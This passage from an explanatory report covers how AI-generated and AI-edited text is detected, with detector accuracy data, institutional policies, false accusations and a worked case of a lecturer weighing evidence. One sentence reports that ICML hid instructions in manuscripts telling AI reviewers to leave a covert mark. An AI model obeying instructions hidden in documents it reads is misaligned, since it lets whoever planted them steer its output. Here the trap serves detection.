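The arithmetic so far applies only if each text is either human-written or AI-generated, but many texts are a mix of the two. Saha and colleagues cite usage data showing that in nearly two thirds of their writing requests to ChatGPT, people asked it to change text they had supplied.

Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, made five versions of the introductions to 30 medical education papers. They ran every version through three free detectors, which give a score from 0 to 100, and asked five researchers in the field to say which of the five kinds each introduction was.

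| How the text came about | ZeroGPT | Phrasly | Grammarly | Readers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 6.5 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 17% |
| ChatGPT corrected spelling and punctuation | 20.2 | 24.8 | 3.0 | 23% |
| ChatGPT edited it for grammar, structure and readability | 43.1 | 45.1 | 11.5 | 30% |
| ChatGPT wrote it from a person's bullet points | 89.9 | 85.6 | 62.5 | 17% |
| ChatGPT wrote it from the title | 92.5 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 10% |

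The readers were right 19% of the time overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The detectors' scores mostly rose with ChatGPT's share of the work, but texts with very different shares can get similar scores. Grammarly's average score was 50 for a fully generated text, close to Phrasly's 45 for a person's text that ChatGPT had edited. ZeroGPT's average was 20 for texts that ChatGPT had only proofread.

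Better detectors make the same kind of mistake less often. Saha and colleagues took peer reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had models polish them without changing their content. Pangram flagged none of the originals but classified 3.1% of the polished versions as fully AI-generated. For GPTZero, the figures were 1% and 3.4%. Many conferences allow reviewers to polish their reviews with AI. If 100 of 1,000 reviews at such a conference were generated, 600 polished and 300 untouched, Pangram would correctly flag about 98 generated reviews and wrongly flag about 19 polished ones, so roughly one in six accused reviewers would have followed the rules.

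Detectors flagged polished reviews more often when the prompt did not tell the model to preserve the content or when the reviewer also uploaded the paper. In these cases, the model sometimes added points of its own.

Detection also weakens when a model drafts and a person revises. Geng and Poibeau cite evidence that accuracy falls as people revise more, and they recommend treating detector results as references, never as decisive. In 258 texts that people wrote together with a model, the model typically produced 77% of the words. Visokay and colleagues' open Pangram model flagged 94% of these texts, and Binoculars flagged 34%. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test set with ten kinds of collaboration, found that detectors that need no training examples tend to weaken on the same kinds of collaboration, so running two of them on a mixed text adds little.

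Some developers no longer classify text only as human or AI. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific papers, has a version with a third class for human text that a model has polished. *MixDetect* (2026) is designed to measure how much AI editing each part of a text contains.

Even with a finer scale, readers can't answer every version of "who wrote this?". If a researcher drafts a review in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it into English, the claims are the researcher's but the wording is the chatbot's, and closer reading can't settle which of them wrote it. In Tabach's experiment, judges had to choose the human text from two that had both come largely from a chatbot. Someone enforcing a rule should judge only what the rule covers, whether that is who had the ideas, who chose the words or whether the writer used AI at all.

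### What institutions do with suspicion

Universities disagree about detectors. CELT, the teaching centre at the University of Kentucky, advises against using them in assessment. It is concerned about false alarms, student privacy and instructors' automation bias. It also warns that instructors may look closely only at flagged students and miss others who used AI. It suggests setting large assignments in stages, having students talk about their work, and saying in the syllabus that an instructor may ask for a meeting.

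Authors Alliance reports that Berkeley Law's May 2026 policy effectively bans AI from coursework except for identifying sources. A high school teacher near Cleveland runs every essay through GPTZero and looks closer when the score is above 50%, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). Turnitin, whose detector many schools use, says its score should not be the sole basis for action against a student, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*.

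Scientific conferences have gone further than most universities. NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) to its 2026 position paper track because Pangram had flagged a large share of their text. It also considered authors' declarations and submission patterns. Saha and colleagues think a detector is unlikely to flag most passages of a paper that AI only polished, if its mistakes on different passages are unrelated. They add that one author's style could cause the same mistake throughout a paper. ICML, another machine learning conference, hid instructions in its 2026 manuscripts for any AI model reading them to leave a covert mark in its review. Such a mark is much stronger evidence of AI use than style, but CELT discourages hidden instructions in coursework because they set teachers against students.

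Wikipedia's strictest procedure also relies on more than style. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it plainly contains unreviewed model output. Typical evidence includes a chatbot's remarks to its user or references that don't exist.

Publishers have mostly avoided routine scanning for AI text. David Shelley, who heads Hachette Book Group, said that detection software would create "a very different sort of atmosphere between authors and publishers", according to The New Publishing Standard. Hachette nevertheless withdrew the novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, notes that readers who analysed the book found the first evidence, and that Hachette acted only after the *New York Times* covered it. The Authors Guild argues that publishers should never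 cancel a contract solely because of an accusation or a detector's score, and should give authors a full chance to defend themselves.

### False accusations

The clearest false accusations concern books published before ChatGPT was released. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 38 of the reviews (4.4%) seemed to accuse the book of being AI-written. One customer accused a 2018 book in 2024, and another said in 2025 that a 2019 book read as if someone had copied it from ChatGPT. The base rate of AI writing among such books is effectively zero, so no stylistic evidence could make the accusation plausible.

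On closer reading, two of the 38 reviews made no such accusation. Of the other 36, seven gave no evidence, eight mainly cited the prose style and seven mainly cited shallow content. Another seven cited something more concrete, such as AI-generated pictures or an author who didn't seem to exist. Four accusations were about one guide to a computer security exam. Such guides follow a published list of topics, so they are formulaic whoever writes them.

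Eight books drew accusations from at least two reviewers, but only four also had concrete evidence against them. In the study, agreement between reviewers counts as a stronger signal when there is also such evidence. Even then, the accusations may not be independent, because reviewers can read one another's comments.

Detectors have also been wrong about individual writers. The Washington Post's *Detecting AI may be impossible. That's a big problem for teachers* reports that in 2023 a student at Concord High School in California wrote an essay to help test Turnitin's detector, which wrongly flagged it as AI-generated. In the Authors Guild's test, a tool called Sidekicker scored all ten human articles between 71% and 100% AI. A detector that flags every text has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its flags provide no evidence. ZeroGPT scored an obituary of Joan Didion 66% AI.

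In the Commonwealth Short Story Prize dispute, readers publicised a Pangram score of 100% AI for the accused author's story. *Granta* and the foundation that runs the prize both stood by the story. The author was cleared, but that doesn't establish what went wrong with the score, since outsiders can't observe how the story was written. Some writers have told the Authors Guild that they now change their style to avoid sounding like AI.

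### Evidence beyond the text

Because the text alone is often inconclusive, the best evidence usually comes from how it was made. Drafts and notes can show an argument developing, and a document's version history shows whether the text grew over several days or arrived in one paste. This evidence can be misread, since some people write in another program and paste the result, and a cheat can retype a generated essay. A single paste is therefore not proof, and its weight, like that of a detector's flag, depends on how likely it would be under each explanation.

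A conversation tests whether a student understands the text they submitted. It works best with questions about particular choices, such as why they used one source and not another. It can still mislead if an honest student is nervous or if a student has prepared well to discuss a generated essay. CELT notes that only direct observation can verify whether somebody used AI, and that requiring proof of the writing process can burden students and distract them from learning. Asking the whole class for drafts, rather than only the students under suspicion, at least spreads that burden fairly.

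### A case from first reading to decision

Suppose a history lecturer allows students to use AI only for spelling and grammar. One essay, on the draining of a Dutch lake, bothers her, and she writes down why before opening any software. The essay uses "not only … but also" four times, and its last paragraph could fit an essay about any canal. She finds no contradictions. She has never tested herself on texts of known origin, so she treats her suspicion only as a reason to look further.

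She guesses that out of 100 essays on the course, 60 are the students' own work, 25 are students' essays that a model has rewritten, and 15 are entirely model-written. The detector flags one of the essays. She assumes that it flags 1% of the untouched essays and 95% of the fully generated ones, but she doesn't know how often it flags rewritten essays. If it flags 3% of them, as Pangram did with the polished reviews, the chance that a model wrote this essay from scratch is 91%. If it flags 64%, as Pangram did when Karr and colleagues had Gemini improve published abstracts, the chance is 46%, slightly lower than the chance that a model rewrote a student's essay.

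She then looks up the fourteen references and finds all but one. She asks the student for notes and drafts and arranges a meeting, without mentioning a penalty. The version history shows that nearly the whole essay was added in two pastes on the evening before the deadline.

The student brings a nine-page draft in Vietnamese, with two weeks of saved versions, that makes the same argument in the same order. She says a chatbot translated it, and she can explain in detail why she gave more space to the steam pumps than to the labourers. She also admits that she asked the chatbot for one more source and never looked it up.

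The lecturer concludes that the student did the research and a model wrote the English. She takes marks off for the invented reference, records the translation as a breach of the spelling-and-grammar rule, and lets the student resubmit the essay with the Vietnamese draft attached. She leaves the detector's score out of the written decision because she no longer needs it.
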